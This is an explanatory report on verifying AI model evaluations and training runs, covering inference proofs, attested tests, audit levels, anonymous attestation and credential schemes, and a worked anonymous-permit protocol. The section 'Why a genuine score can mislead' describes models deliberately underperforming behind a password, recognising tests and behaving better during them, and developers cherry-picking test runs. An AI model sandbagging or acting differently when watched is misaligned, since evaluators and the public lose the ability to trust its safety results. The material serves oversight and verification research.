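Like the earlier proof systems for training, FlashProve proves a whole-number version of the calculation, while commercial services use floating-point numbers. The two versions give nearly the same probabilities for the next token, but a tiny rounding difference can reverse the order of two close candidates, such as "safe" at 30.1% and "secure" at 30.0%. FlashProve also assumes that the model always chooses the most likely token, while commercial services often pick at random among likely tokens.

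Small differences between the two versions add up over a reply. If they agreed on 99% of tokens, a 300-token reply would match throughout only 5% of the time. Anthropic's researchers compared 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference with the whole-number model, and Ticong reports that none matched the whole-number model's most likely token at every position. An honest developer that tested the whole-number version but served the ordinary one therefore could not prove its normal replies under the strict rule. FlashProve has a looser rule that tolerates some deviations, but passing it does not establish how the text was produced.

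In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to prove the floating-point calculation that the service actually performs. The developer commits to the weights, the number format, any hidden instructions and the rule for picking tokens. Software records intermediate results while the model runs, and the developer later proves randomly selected pieces of the calculation, allowing for the rounding expected in each piece. Across five models, none of about 1.85 million honestly computed blocks exceeded the rounding tolerance. In a separate test, the checker rejected all 13 kinds of cheating tried, including skipped layers, 4-bit weights and altered hidden instructions.

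With the default settings, sampling still lets the developer falsify just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every reply. Song chose this threshold to catch money-saving cheats such as switching to a smaller model, which changes nearly everything. Lowering the threshold to 10% would take 2,073 samples instead of 315, making each proof about 6.6 times as much work. Even a 10% threshold would not protect a safety test, because changing a single word from "yes" to "no" can change the score.

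Song's prototype is also far from the scale of FlashProve. The largest model for which it has proved a full reply, using the intended number of samples, has 0.6 billion parameters, and a proof takes about 103 times as long as generating the reply. Song suggests proving 1% of replies, which brings the average proving time down to roughly the time spent serving the model. As with sampled training steps, the developer has to commit to its replies before the ones to be checked are chosen at random. If it had substituted another model for 5% of replies, 90 random checks would catch it with 99% probability.

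A checker who already has the weights can use much less demanding methods. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) takes a fingerprint of the model's intermediate results, which the checker can compare with its own calculation. In the paper's tests, the method detected every unauthorised change to the model, prompt or precision without a false alarm. Song gives the fingerprint's size as 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 KB for a 1,024-token reply, compared with 18.78 MB for FlashProve. An outside evaluator normally has no access to the weights, but the developer's own security team does. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that developers have their own reason to want such checks, since an insider or intruder could tamper with a deployed model.

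Attestable Audits also lets a developer have the 4-bit version of a model tested and serve the full version, with a signed statement that the first came from the second. The paper treats the test of the 4-bit version as a valid approximation. The signature proves where that version came from, but not that the two behave alike, and in the paper's own experiment the 4-bit model scored 51.4% and the 16-bit model 58.9%. In a test of dangerous abilities, an error in that direction would make the served model look safer than it is. An evaluator should therefore insist on testing the version that the public will use.

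The same weights can also behave differently with different instructions or settings. Commercial services usually put hidden instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's question, and may limit how long the model reasons. If the developer tested the model with a strict system prompt and served it without one, the hash of the weights would be the same. The comparison therefore has to cover the whole configuration, including any filters that block dangerous questions. Song notes that FlashProve does not cover hidden prompts or hidden reasoning.

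### Why a genuine score can mislead

Even if the evaluator has proof that the declared test gave the declared score on the model now in service, the score may be a poor measure of safety. An attestation is equally valid for ten easy questions and a thousand hard ones. In the Cambridge protocol, users see only the hash of the test, so they depend on the regulator to have approved a good one.

The result also depends on elicitation, meaning how hard the evaluator tried to get the model to perform, and a TEE would sign the score whether elicitation was strong or weak. For example, about a tenth of Llama's MMLU answers in the enclave were in a form that the test program could not read, and excluding them raises its accuracy from 51.4% to 57.4%. Schnabl and colleagues also compare their 16-bit result of 58.9% with a published Llama figure of 66.7%, and attribute the difference to five worked examples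 in each prompt.

In a test for dangerous abilities, a low score is the good result, so the developer has an incentive to elicit less than the model's best work. The evaluator should therefore control the prompts, allow the model several attempts, and give it the tools that a malicious user would have. Schnabl and colleagues mention that the preparation step could include further training, so an evaluator might also train the model briefly inside the TEE to bring out abilities that prompts alone do not reveal.

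Schnabl and colleagues also cite research showing that language models can deliberately underperform in evaluations. A developer could train a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. The tested and served weights would be identical and every hash would match, but the test would still miss the ability. Reading the weights would not readily reveal the password either.

Test questions often differ from what ordinary users write, so a model may recognise a test and behave more carefully during it than afterwards, without needing a password. Signs of this might appear in the model's written reasoning, but an evaluator who receives only a single score never sees that reasoning. The test program could count such signs in the reasoning and release the count with the score, which would reveal only a few more bits. However, a model could also recognise a test without writing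 anything about it.

A model that sometimes gives dangerous answers can pass an honest test by chance. Suppose it gives a dangerous answer to 0.5% of prompts, and passing means giving none in 500 random prompts. The model has an 8% chance of passing. If the developer can repeat the test 20 times with fresh prompts and publish only the best result, the chance rises to 82%, even though every attestation is genuine. To prevent this, the log has to record each test when it starts, so that a test without a published result is visible. Under the protocol, the TEE already publishes an attestation before it receives any files, so logging that attestation would be enough.

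### Where attested tests fit in an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to judge how much such evidence contributes. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit of a developer deserves. At higher levels, auditors make fewer assumptions, rely less on what the company tells them, and examine the whole organisation rather than mainly one system.

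| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice | Recommended starting point for frontier AI generally |
| AAL-2 | More access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a fuller view of risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and a wider examination than AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
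| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An attested test does not by itself meet any of these levels. It only saves auditors from taking the company's word for which test was run on which model, and with what result. That would be useful in an AAL-2 audit, and it is hard to see how auditors could rule out deception at AAL-4 without something similar. But a company could deceive them in many other ways, for example by withholding a worrying internal report. Brundage and colleagues warn against treating an evaluation of one component as an assessment of the whole organisation.

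The strength of the evidence also depends on who might be cheating. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI models in use. Fifteen rely on technology that major providers already run commercially, but none is adequate against a state that deploys a model and has the resources to attack the checks. These ratings were published two months before FlashProve. A proof that needs no trusted chip would give such a state one less target, but the state could still show inspectors one model and use another elsewhere.

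Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse automatically when those conditions change, because a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Attestation suits this well because updating the model changes its hash, so a user's software can reject the old score without waiting for an auditor to notice the update. A developer that updates its model often would need to retest it often, which is another reason to automate the tests.

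Users cannot automatically check models that a company uses only internally, because they never receive answers from those models for which they could request a proof. Brundage and colleagues want audits to include these models, since a model can cause harm without reaching the public. An auditor would need access to the company's internal systems and a way to learn which models exist.

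## Proving authorisation without revealing identity

The methods so far produce evidence about machines, programs and models. The developer in the running example also declares that somebody with permission started the run, and wants to prove this without naming anyone. Cryptographers have worked on such problems since the 1980s. Some of their tools let a computer prove that it is genuine without revealing which computer it is, and others let a person prove that they hold a permit without revealing their name.

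### Names, pseudonyms and unlinkable visits

Suppose an accreditation body licenses 200 safety testers, and one of them logs in to a test system on Monday, Wednesday and Friday. If the log lists "Tester 38" each time, the tester has a pseudonym, and the operator can connect the visits without knowing the tester's name. The visits are unlinkable if the log shows only that a licensed tester came on each day, because the operator cannot tell whether one tester came three times or three testers came once each.

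Either way, the tester is anonymous as long as the operator cannot work out which of the 200 people it was. Those 200 people are the anonymity set. A pseudonym gives weaker protection, because a slip on Wednesday, such as signing a comment with a real name, also identifies the tester's work on Monday and Friday. The set also shrinks with every detail the tester reveals. If the tester proves a speciality in biology and only four of the 200 have one, the operator has a one in four chance of guessing the name.

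Hiding a person's identity does not hide the processor or the organisation. An engineer can log in anonymously to a server whose attestation identifies the exact processor, and sales records may lead to the organisation that bought it. A signature can also conceal the processor but identify the organisation. However good the cryptography is, internet addresses and login times can reveal the person, the processor or the organisation.

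### Hiding which chip signed

The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, faced this problem when it designed the trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip for computers. A TPM can sign statements about the software a computer has loaded. If the TPM always signed with the same key, every website that checked the signature could recognise the computer.

Putting the same key into every TPM would make them indistinguishable. However, Camenisch points out in *Better Privacy for Trusted Computing Platforms* that extracting the key from a single chip would then make it impossible to tell real chips from fake ones.

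The group's original solution was a privacy certificate authority. Each TPM has a permanent key that the authority knows. Before dealing with a website, the TPM generates a temporary key and sends it to the authority, using the permanent key to show which TPM sent it. The authority certifies the temporary key, and the website sees only that key and its certificate. If the TPM uses a new key for every visit, the websites alone cannot link its visits to one another.

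The authority knows which chip received which temporary key, so a website can identify the chips if the authority shares its records with the website or somebody steals them. The authority also has to be online for every transaction, and websites have to trust it to certify only genuine chips. Camenisch thought the need for so much trust was the worse problem, because it was unclear who would run such a service.

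### Direct Anonymous Attestation

*Direct Anonymous Attestation* (Brickell, Camenisch and Chen, 2004) describes a scheme, known as DAA, that does not require an authority to take part in each transaction. A chip obtains one certificate from an issuer and afterwards proves that it has a certificate without showing it.

The issuer, which could be the chip's manufacturer, first publishes four numbers, n, R, S and Z, where n is the product of two large secret primes. The results in the joining stage are remainders after division by n.

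1. The chip picks a secret number f and a random number v′. It sends the issuer U = R^f × S^v′, with a zero-knowledge proof that it knows both exponents. The random v′ hides f. The issuer also checks the chip's permanent key, so it knows which chip is joining.
2. The issuer picks a random number v″ and a prime e, and calculates A = (Z / (U × S^v″))^(1/e). Only somebody who knows the secret primes can take this root.
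3. The issuer sends A, e and v″ to the chip, which calculates v = v′ + v″. The chip now has numbers that satisfy A^e × R^f × S^v = Z.

These numbers amount to the issuer's signature on f, although the issuer never saw f. The real protocol splits f into two parts for speed. To sign a message later, the chip does the following:

1. It takes a number ζ, called the base, and calculates a pseudonym N = ζ^f, using a separate arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly recover f from N.
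2. It proves in zero knowledge that it knows A, e, f and v satisfying the equation above, and that N contains the same f.
3. It ties the proof to the message. Instead of waiting for a random challenge, as in Schnorr's protocol, the chip uses a hash of its opening numbers and the message as the challenge. This turns the proof into a signature that anyone can check.

The verifier needs only the issuer's public key to check the signature, and learns that some chip with a valid certificate signed the message. The issuer cannot identify the chip either, even if it shares data with the verifier, because the signature does not contain the certificate. The message can be a new attestation key that the TPM generates internally and then uses to sign reports in the ordinary way.

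The base determines whether a verifier can link two signatures. In the small example used for Schnorr's protocol, results are remainders after division by 23 and the secret is 6. Base 3 gives the pseudonym 16, the remainder of 3^6 = 729. Base 4 gives 2, the remainder of 4^6 = 4,096. With numbers of realistic size, nobody without the secret can tell that the two pseudonyms belong to the same chip. A chip that picks a random base each time therefore produces unlinkable signatures. If the base comes from the verifier's name, the chip always has the same pseudonym with that verifier and a different one with every other verifier. Adding the date to the name gives the chip a new pseudonym every day.

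In the running example, this could let the evaluator confirm that 1,250 reports come from 1,250 different servers. If every server used a base derived from the name of the run, the evaluator would expect 1,250 different pseudonyms. A developer that signed two reports with one stolen key would produce the same pseudonym twice. The next run would have a new base, so the evaluator could not recognise any servers from the previous one.

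Verifiers can also use pseudonyms to detect leaked keys. If somebody extracts a chip's secret and publishes it, verifiers add it to a list and calculate the pseudonym it would produce. With 6 on the list, a verifier using base 3 rejects any signature with the pseudonym 16. This check works with random bases too, but always requires the secret to be public. If a thief keeps the secret private, verifiers can notice only that one pseudonym appears too often, which requires a repeated base. With random bases, the thief could run any number of fake chips undetected.

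Camenisch proposed a way to count uses without letting the service link them. The chip first shows a counter, which may be the service itself, the same pseudonym each time. If the chip has not exceeded its limit, it receives an anonymous certificate that works once, with one service. It then presents that certificate with a random base, and nobody can link the certificate to the pseudonym. This requires no new hardware, because it changes only the part of the protocol that runs outside the TPM.

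Manufacturers put DAA into millions of chips, but the details were hard to get right. Camenisch, Chen and colleagues describe a flaw in the interface of the later TPM 2.0 standard in *One TPM to Bind Them All*. The computer containing the chip could make the chip raise chosen numbers to the power of its secret. That could reduce the strength of a typical key from 128 bits to 85, making an attack almost nine trillion times easier. The flaw also let anyone who took over a computer test whether its chip had produced old anonymous signatures. An earlier proposal to fix another flaw would have let a sabotaged chip hide information in its signatures, such as its own identity. Camenisch and colleagues designed a version without these problems, and the Trusted Computing Group adopted some of their changes.

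### Revoking a chip that nobody can identify

DAA with random bases has no remedy if a verifier sees a suspicious signature but does not have the secret that produced it. Intel's Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) extends DAA to add one. Brickell and Li, in *Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID)*, give the example of a chip that registers with a bank and signs a statement that it securely holds a certain login key. If that key later turns up in malware, the bank has good evidence that somebody has broken into the chip, but it still doesn't know which chip it was or what its EPID secret is.

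The bank can have the signature itself put on a revocation list. Every EPID signature contains a base B and a pseudonym K = B^f, where f is the chip's secret. Once the signature is listed, any chip that signs must also prove, for every pair (B, K) on the list, that its own secret would not have produced that pseudonym. Suppose the listed pair is (3, 16) and the arithmetic is modulo 23. A chip with the secret 7 can give the proof because 3^7 leaves 2, but the broken chip cannot, because its secret is 6 and 3^6 leaves 16. Honest chips stay anonymous and unlinkable.

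Signing time grows with the length of the revocation list. Brickell and Li give a signing time of under 20 milliseconds, plus up to 10 milliseconds for each revoked signature, so a list of 1,000 could add ten seconds. A chip can do most of this work before it receives the message. When the list gets too long, the issuer can start a new group and admit only chips that prove they are not on the old list.

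A revocation list could also be used to track a chip. A verifier could put one old signature on a private list and recognise the chip that made it whenever that chip returned and failed the test. EPID limits this by having chips accept only lists signed by a revocation authority. The chip can also tell its owner that it is on a list, though its built-in rules determine when. Brickell and Li suggest using the same mechanism in identity cards for government watch lists, so an authority that misused revocation could use it for surveillance.

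### Group signatures

A group signature also shows that some member of a group signed, but a designated party, often called the group manager, can open the signature to find out which one. Brickell and colleagues describe DAA as a group signature that nobody can open.

| | Ordinary certificate | DAA, random base | DAA, named base | EPID, random base | Group signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier learns who signed | Yes | No | No | No | No |
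| Another party can find out | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, the manager |
| Verifier can link two signatures | Yes | No | Yes, with the same base | No | No |
| Verifier can exclude a signer known only from a signature | Yes | No | Yes, for that base | Yes | Yes |

The ability to open signatures, or identify who made them, matters when signers may be held accountable. With EPID, a regulator could bar the signer of a harmful instruction from future use but could never learn their name. A group signature would let the regulator identify the signer, but anyone who stole the manager's key could also identify the signers of both old and new messages. There is little reason to take that risk for laptops, which sign mostly to show that they are genuine.

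### What current server chips reveal

Intel built EPID into its processors and ran a service that checked EPID attestations from SGX, its older TEE. It closed that service on 2 April 2025. It had already left EPID out of its main server line, starting with the third-generation Xeon Scalable chips. Intel said data centre customers preferred ordinary ECDSA signatures because these gave them more control and relied less on Intel's infrastructure. Intel also says that all its products with TDX support ECDSA attestation.

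ECDSA attestation identifies the machine. Under a format specification from Intel (2020), the certified key is unique to the processor or platform, and every certificate must include a 16-byte platform identifier. Intel's *Strengthen Enclave Trust with Attestation* lists preventing anonymity where it is not permitted as a reason to choose ECDSA attestation. Even while EPID was available, Intel recommended its linkable mode to protect against compromised keys.

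AMD offers two kinds of signing key. Its *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes a key unique to each chip, whose certificate includes a hardware identifier. Its *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes a key that belongs to a cloud provider, so the signature alone does not identify the chip, though the certificate names the provider. AWS uses the chip's own key on servers reserved for one customer and the provider's key on shared servers.

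| Attestation key | Unique to | What the certificate identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX and TDX, ECDSA | Processor or platform | The platform |
| AMD SEV-SNP, chip key | Chip | The chip |
| AMD SEV-SNP, provider key | Cloud provider | The provider |
| NVIDIA data centre GPUs | GPU | The GPU |
| Intel SGX, EPID (service closed in 2025) | Chip, but verified with a key shared by a group | The group |

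None of the keys now in use for these products hides both the chip and the organisation. The TPM 2.0 standard still includes DAA, and an IETF draft describes DAA's joining and signing protocols for remote attestation. But server vendors had little commercial reason to keep it, because companies that rent out servers know which machines they own and usually want to recognise them.

A service that checks attestations could restore some privacy by examining the identifying evidence and issuing a signed result that omits the chip's identity. In one setting, Google's cloud already replaces the raw evidence with a token signed by Google. In *πCreds*, Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026) ran a program there in a TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 attached, and received a token containing the machine's measurements. A service that removed identifiers would still see every chip's identity,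 so it would in effect be a privacy certificate authority.

### Blind signatures

The oldest way for a person to prove authorisation without revealing their identity is the blind signature, which David Chaum invented in the early 1980s. It lets an official sign a document without reading it, as if through an envelope lined with carbon paper. The accreditation body could use blind signatures to give each tester ten single-use tokens for the test system without being able to tell later who used which token.

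With RSA, the issuer has a public key, n and e, and a private key d. The tester picks a random serial number and hashes it to get m. The procedure is then as follows, with all results again remainders after division by n:

1. The tester picks a random number r and sends the issuer m × r^e.
2. The issuer checks the tester's identity and signs what it received, which gives (m × r^e)^d = m^d × r. The r appears on its own because raising a number to the power e and then d returns the original number.
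3. The tester divides by r and is left with m^d, an ordinary RSA signature on m.

With the toy key from earlier, n is 33, e is 3 and d is 7. Suppose m is 4 and the tester picks r = 8. Since 8^3 = 512 leaves 17 when divided by 33, the tester calculates 4 × 17 = 68, which leaves 2, and sends 2 to the issuer. The issuer signs it by calculating 2^7 = 128, which leaves 29. The tester then finds the number that leaves 29 when multiplied by 8, which is 16. The issuer would have produced the same signature by signing 4 directly.

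The issuer saw only the 2. A different r would have turned a different message into the same 2, so the issuer cannot work out which message it signed. When the tester later hands over the serial number and signature, the test system checks the signature and, to prevent copies of a token from being reused, looks up the serial number in a list of used ones. If the number is new, the system adds it to the list and lets the tester in.

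Privacy Pass is a standard for tokens of this kind. *Anonymous credentials*, a primer on a cryptography blog, estimates that billions of people probably use it every day through Apple, Google and Cloudflare, mostly without knowing. One of its main uses is to show a website that a visitor is not a bot, without making the visitor solve a puzzle. Privacy Pass also has a faster version that doesn't use RSA, but checking its tokens requires the issuer's secret key.

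A token can also contain extra text that the issuer does not see, such as a website's name and a date, which stops anyone from using it elsewhere or later. Some websites send each visitor a random challenge that the token must contain. The visitor then has to fetch the token during the visit, which creates a privacy problem. If the issuer signs a token at 10:00:01 and the website receives one at 10:00:02, they can compare times and guess that they saw the same person. Guessing this is hard at a company like Cloudflare, which handles hundreds of thousands of requests a second, but it would be easy for a service that issues a few tokens a week. Collecting tokens well in advance avoids the problem.

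### Credentials with several attributes

A blind token proves only that its holder was entitled to one. A tester might need to prove a speciality in biology without revealing a name or employer, and might want to use one credential many times. BBS signatures, named after the cryptographers Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, allow both. *The BBS Signature Scheme* (Looker, Kalos and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft standard for them. EPID comes from the same family of schemes.

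The issuer writes the attributes as numbers m1, m2 and so on, for example for the tester's name, employer, speciality and expiry date. In simplified form, it combines them with fixed public numbers and signs the result with its private key x and a random number e:

B = g × h1^m1 × h2^m2 × h3^m3 × h4^m4

A = B^(1/(x + e))

The pair A and e is a single short signature on all the attributes. To use it, the tester disguises A by raising it to a fresh random power. The tester then discloses the speciality and proves in zero knowledge that the disguised value comes from a valid signature on that speciality and three hidden attributes. The verifier learns nothing about the hidden attributes. It also cannot tell whether two proofs came from the same credential, because each proof looks like new random data. The tester can include a random number from the verifier in the proof to prevent anyone from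 replaying the proof later.

These proofs are small. *Revisiting Keyed-Verification Anonymous Credentials* (Orrù, 2024) calculates that a presentation with five hidden attributes takes 384 bytes in a variant of BBS in which the issuer also checks the proofs. The messaging app Signal uses a related type of credential for private groups.

The issuer can still identify a tester by signing that tester's credential with a key it uses for nobody else, because any proof checked with that key would have to come from that tester. Holders therefore need a way to confirm that everyone has the same key, for example through the public logs described earlier for software. An unusual number of signed attributes can also single somebody out, and Looker and colleagues list both this number and the issuer's key among their privacy considerations.

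A large enough quantum computer could forge BBS credentials but could not reveal the hidden attributes in old proofs, so a tester who uses BBS today does not risk exposure if one is built decades later.

The issuer can be an automated system rather than a staffed office. In the πCreds prototype, a program inside a TEE fetches documents from a person's accounts, a language model reads them, and the TEE signs a credential stating the conclusion. Breckenridge and colleagues also propose having the model inspect a company's private source code and certify, for example, that the code deletes customers' card numbers after processing. However, these credentials contain the holder's public key, so separate uses can be linked unless the holder combines the credentials with another scheme. A credential from a compromised TEE also remains valid after the machine is repaired.

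### Use limits, expiry and lending

Unlinkability makes abuse harder to notice. The operator of an ordinary website can see one account logging in from twenty cities in an hour. But if twenty people share an anonymous credential, the verifier sees twenty valid proofs and has no reason to connect them.

A credential can limit how often it is used by including a secret number k that the issuer signs without seeing. Suppose the limit is three uses a day. For each use, the holder calculates a serial number from k, the date and a counter i, using a keyed function whose results look random. The holder sends the serial number and proves in zero knowledge that it comes from the k in the credential and that i is 1, 2 or 3. A fourth use on the same day would have to repeat a serial number, and the verifier would find it on its list of those already used. The next day's serial numbers are all new, and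 nobody can link them to the old ones. If several services accept the credential, they have to share the list, or the holder can use up the full limit at each one.

An exact expiry date can identify a credential's holder, for example if only one tester's credential expires on 17 May. To avoid this, the holder can prove that the date is later than today without revealing it. More simply, the issuer can give everybody the same expiry date, such as the end of the quarter, and let holders disclose it.

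To revoke a credential early, an issuer can use EPID's method, in which each holder proves that they are not on the revocation list. Orrù describes another family of systems, which keep a Merkle tree of holders' secrets and require each holder to prove that theirs is present or absent. If the tree contains current members, the issuer revokes a credential by removing its entry, and the proof stays short however many entries are removed. Blind tokens are harder to revoke because the issuer cannot recognise them. It can refuse to issue more to a holder, but must either wait for the holder's old tokens to expire or change its key, which invalidates everyone's tokens.

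A thief who copies a BBS signature and its attributes, perhaps from the issuer's database, could impersonate the holder. *Blind BBS Signatures* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2026) prevents this with the same kind of hidden secret. The holder commits to a secret before the credential exists, and the issuer signs the commitment along with the other attributes. Nobody can produce a proof without the secret, even with everything the issuer has.

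This does not stop a holder from giving the secret to a friend. To discourage that, the issuer can require a secret key that is generated inside a security chip, such as a phone's, and cannot leave it. The holder must then prove possession of both the credential and this device key. Kalos and Bernstein leave this proof outside their draft but design the scheme so that developers can add it. To lend the credential, the holder would have to lend the phone too, losing the use of it but remaining able to demand it back.

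Hardware binding doesn't stop a willing holder from keeping the phone and approving requests for somebody else over the internet. If an attacker extracts the key from one phone, they can make any number of copies, and unlinkability hides the copies from the verifier. Adding a use limit reduces the damage, since all the copies together could make only three visits a day.

### Anonymous access at Apple and WhatsApp

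Two large services already combine attestation with anonymous access. Apple's security documentation says that each request to Private Cloud Compute includes a single-use credential, based on RSA blind signatures, which shows that the request is legitimate without tying it to a user. The request travels through a relay run by another company, so Apple's servers do not receive the phone's internet address. Only attested servers can read the content.

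Anonymity also makes the servers less attractive to attack. The equipment that assigns requests to servers has no information about who sent them, so an attacker who broke into one server could not direct a chosen person's requests to it. To read that person's data, the attacker would have to compromise a large share of the servers or have the person's request reach a compromised server by chance.

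WhatsApp's Private Processing, which runs AI features on private messages, works in much the same way. According to Meta, WhatsApp's owner, the app takes these steps:

1. It obtains anonymous credentials, which later show that a request comes from a genuine copy of WhatsApp.
2. It connects through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address from Meta.
3. It checks the TEE's attestation against a public log kept by a third party, and sets up an encrypted connection.
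4. It sends the request, encrypted with a key that only the phone and the TEE have.

In both systems, the relay receives the user's address but cannot read the request, which the company handles without receiving the address. If the two shared their records, they could try to link addresses to requests by time. The credential protects only the user's identity. The messages' privacy depends on the attestation, so the connection flaw that Sardar's group reported in WhatsApp's system could still expose what an anonymous user wrote.

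These systems hide users from a service, whereas the developer in the running example wants to hide its staff, and perhaps itself, from a regulator. Apple and Meta have very large anonymity sets, but only a handful of companies can train the largest models. In Apple's system, the servers attest to the user's phone, and Apple does not need to hide that it owns them. A developer using an anonymous permit for a training run would also have to attest its own servers, and with today's Intel, AMD or NVIDIA keys, that attestation could identify the company even if the permit did not.

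## An anonymous permit for a training run, worked through

A developer that gives its own name can still keep secret which engineer started a run. The illustrative protocol below does this with existing components. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a system that combines anonymous credentials with attested training of a large model. Apple and WhatsApp combine anonymous credentials with attestation for answering requests. Breckenridge and colleagues suggest pairing the credentials that their TEE issues with zk-creds, an existing scheme that adds anonymous use limits, revocation and protection against copying. Ansari reports that no prototype exists even for the simpler idea of requiring several parties to sign before a training run can start.

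### From enrolment to the finished model

In this version, the issuer is a regulator, and the evaluator checks runs on its behalf. Each of the developer's 1,250 servers starts a small public program, the launcher, inside its protected virtual machine. The attestation covers the launcher, which hashes the developer's secret training program and everything the program loads.

1. An engineer shows the issuer proof of identity and employment. The engineer's security chip generates a secret, k, and the issuer signs a credential without seeing k. The credential also contains the engineer's name and employer, the largest run the holder may start, and an expiry date at the end of the quarter, which is the same for everyone.
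2. The developer hashes together its training program, the Merkle root of its data, the starting weights, the settings, the declared total of 3×10^25 operations and a long random string. It sends the result, c, to the evaluator, along with its own name and the declared total.
3. The evaluator replies with a random number, r. Both sides hash c and r together to get a run number, R.
4. The engineer's device sends the evaluator and the servers a zero-knowledge proof tied to R. The proof shows that an employee of this developer holds a current credential for a run of this size. It comes with a serial number calculated from k, the quarter and a counter that can only be 1 or 2, so each holder can start two runs a quarter.
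5. The launcher on each server hashes what it is about to load, recalculates c and R, and checks the engineer's proof. If everything matches, it generates a key pair and requests an attestation report. The report's field for a random number contains a hash of R, the proof and the new public key.
6. The evaluator checks the proof with the issuer's public key and confirms that 1,250 different servers sent reports with the same R. If the serial number is new, the evaluator publishes it with R and sends the launchers a signed message to begin.
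7. When training ends, the launchers sign a hash of the finished weights together with R. The evaluator can compare this hash with the model that the developer later submits for a safety test.

| Message | Recipient | What the recipient learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | Issuer | The engineer's name and employer | The secret k, and later uses of the credential |
| Commitment c | Evaluator | The developer's name and the size of the run | The code, data, weights and settings |
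| Random number r | Developer | Nothing about anyone | – |
| Permit proof | Evaluator and servers | An eligible employee approved run R | Which employee |
| Attestation reports | Evaluator | Which chips took part, and that they loaded the configuration behind c | The configuration itself |
| List entry | Everyone | R, the serial number and the date | The engineer's name |
| Final hash | Evaluator | Which weights the run produced | The weights |

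The permit hides the engineer's name from the issuer and the evaluator, but probably not from the developer, whose own login records would show which engineer used which device. The exchange also doesn't show that the data and settings meet the rules, so the evaluator would still need to inspect samples or get proofs that they do.

### Tying the permit to the run

If the engineer's proof showed only that somebody with a permit had approved a run, the developer could obtain a proof for a small experiment and send it with the reports from a much larger run. Tying the proof to R prevents this. If the developer changes the dataset, c changes, so R changes and the old proof fails. An old proof for the same configuration also fails, because the evaluator chooses r only after receiving c.

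The same problem arises with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, argue that knowing who an agent is, or that a user gave it a task, does not establish that a particular request is allowed. They propose a zero-knowledge proof that ties together the agent, the request, the circumstances and the policy. If the proof were not tied to the agent, a different agent could reuse it, and if it were not tied to the request, it could authorise an action that nobody intended.

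Their prototype leaves out the circumstances. It also identifies each agent by a fixed hash of its secret, so a verifier could recognise the agent every time, which an anonymous permit has to prevent. A machine may also carry out something other than the request the verifier approved, which they describe as an open problem. The launcher in the training protocol partly solves this problem, provided that the evaluator trusts the chips and the training program cannot read the launcher's key. If the program could read the key, it could sign a false hash of the finished weights.

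A deployed system can lack a check like this even when its documentation describes one. Each request to Apple's Private Cloud Compute carries a long-lived token, which shows that the device is eligible, and a one-time token obtained using the long-lived one. Apple's documentation says that its servers check that the two are linked. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) replaced one or both tokens with those of another Mac, and the requests still worked. The servers also accepted a long-lived token after the researchers overwrote its signature with zeros, although the published source code includes a check for this.

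An evaluator should therefore test such a system with mismatched permits and reports before relying on it. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) recommends this kind of testing and says it could have caught many of the problems in WhatsApp's system.

### How many people it could have been

The size of an anonymity set can be expressed in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss, and each further bit doubles the number of possibilities, so n equally likely candidates give log2(n) bits. All the numbers in the table are illustrative, including the five developers assumed to be capable of the run.

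| What the evaluator cannot tell | Candidates | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Which developer started the run | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| Which developer, if only two had 10,000 chips free | 2 | 1 bit |
| Which permit holder at a named developer | 300 | 8.2 bits |
| Which permit holder, if only the pre-training team starts such runs | 12 | 3.6 bits |
| Which accredited tester signed a safety result | 200 | 7.6 bits |
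| Which tester, if the result required a speciality in biology | 4 | 2 bits |

The 2.3 bits for the developer are a maximum. If the evaluator already thought one company 60% likely and the other four 10% each, only 1.8 bits would be left. To keep even that much, the developer would have to leave its name out of the protocol and hide the identities of its chips. Current certificates reveal those identities, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes for NVIDIA's GPUs.

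The run would also leave traces outside the protocol. Ansari lists what cloud providers already record for billing and operations, including the type and number of chips, the hours used, the network layout and the power drawn. If each chip drew one kilowatt including cooling, the cluster would use 240,000 kilowatt-hours a day, compared with the figure of about 3,600 a day that Ansari gives for training the language model BLOOM. Power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, for example. But this evaluator already knows that a training run of a certain size began on a certain day, and only has to work out which of five companies' electricity use rose then.

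The protocol's messages can reveal the server's location. An evaluator in London that receives a server's reply to a random number within 4 milliseconds knows the server is at most 600 km away, because no signal travels faster than light. A developer could hide this by delaying the server's replies. It would have more trouble hiding that the run was its own if it released a model soon after the run ended and published a training total of 3×10^25 operations. Gloria Z also warns that the timing and volume of traffic can identify users even when their data is encrypted.

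*Penrose* (McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) describes a setting in which anonymity for GPUs is more plausible. Its system lets chip designers collect performance data without learning whose GPU it came from. The data travels encrypted through Tor, a network that hides internet addresses, and the designers see only totals. The system needs many participants, many of them running the same popular programs, and the simulations covered 100,000 GPUs. A secret training program used by only one developer would form a group of its own. With only five developers, hiding which organisation is involved takes a lot of work and provides very little anonymity.

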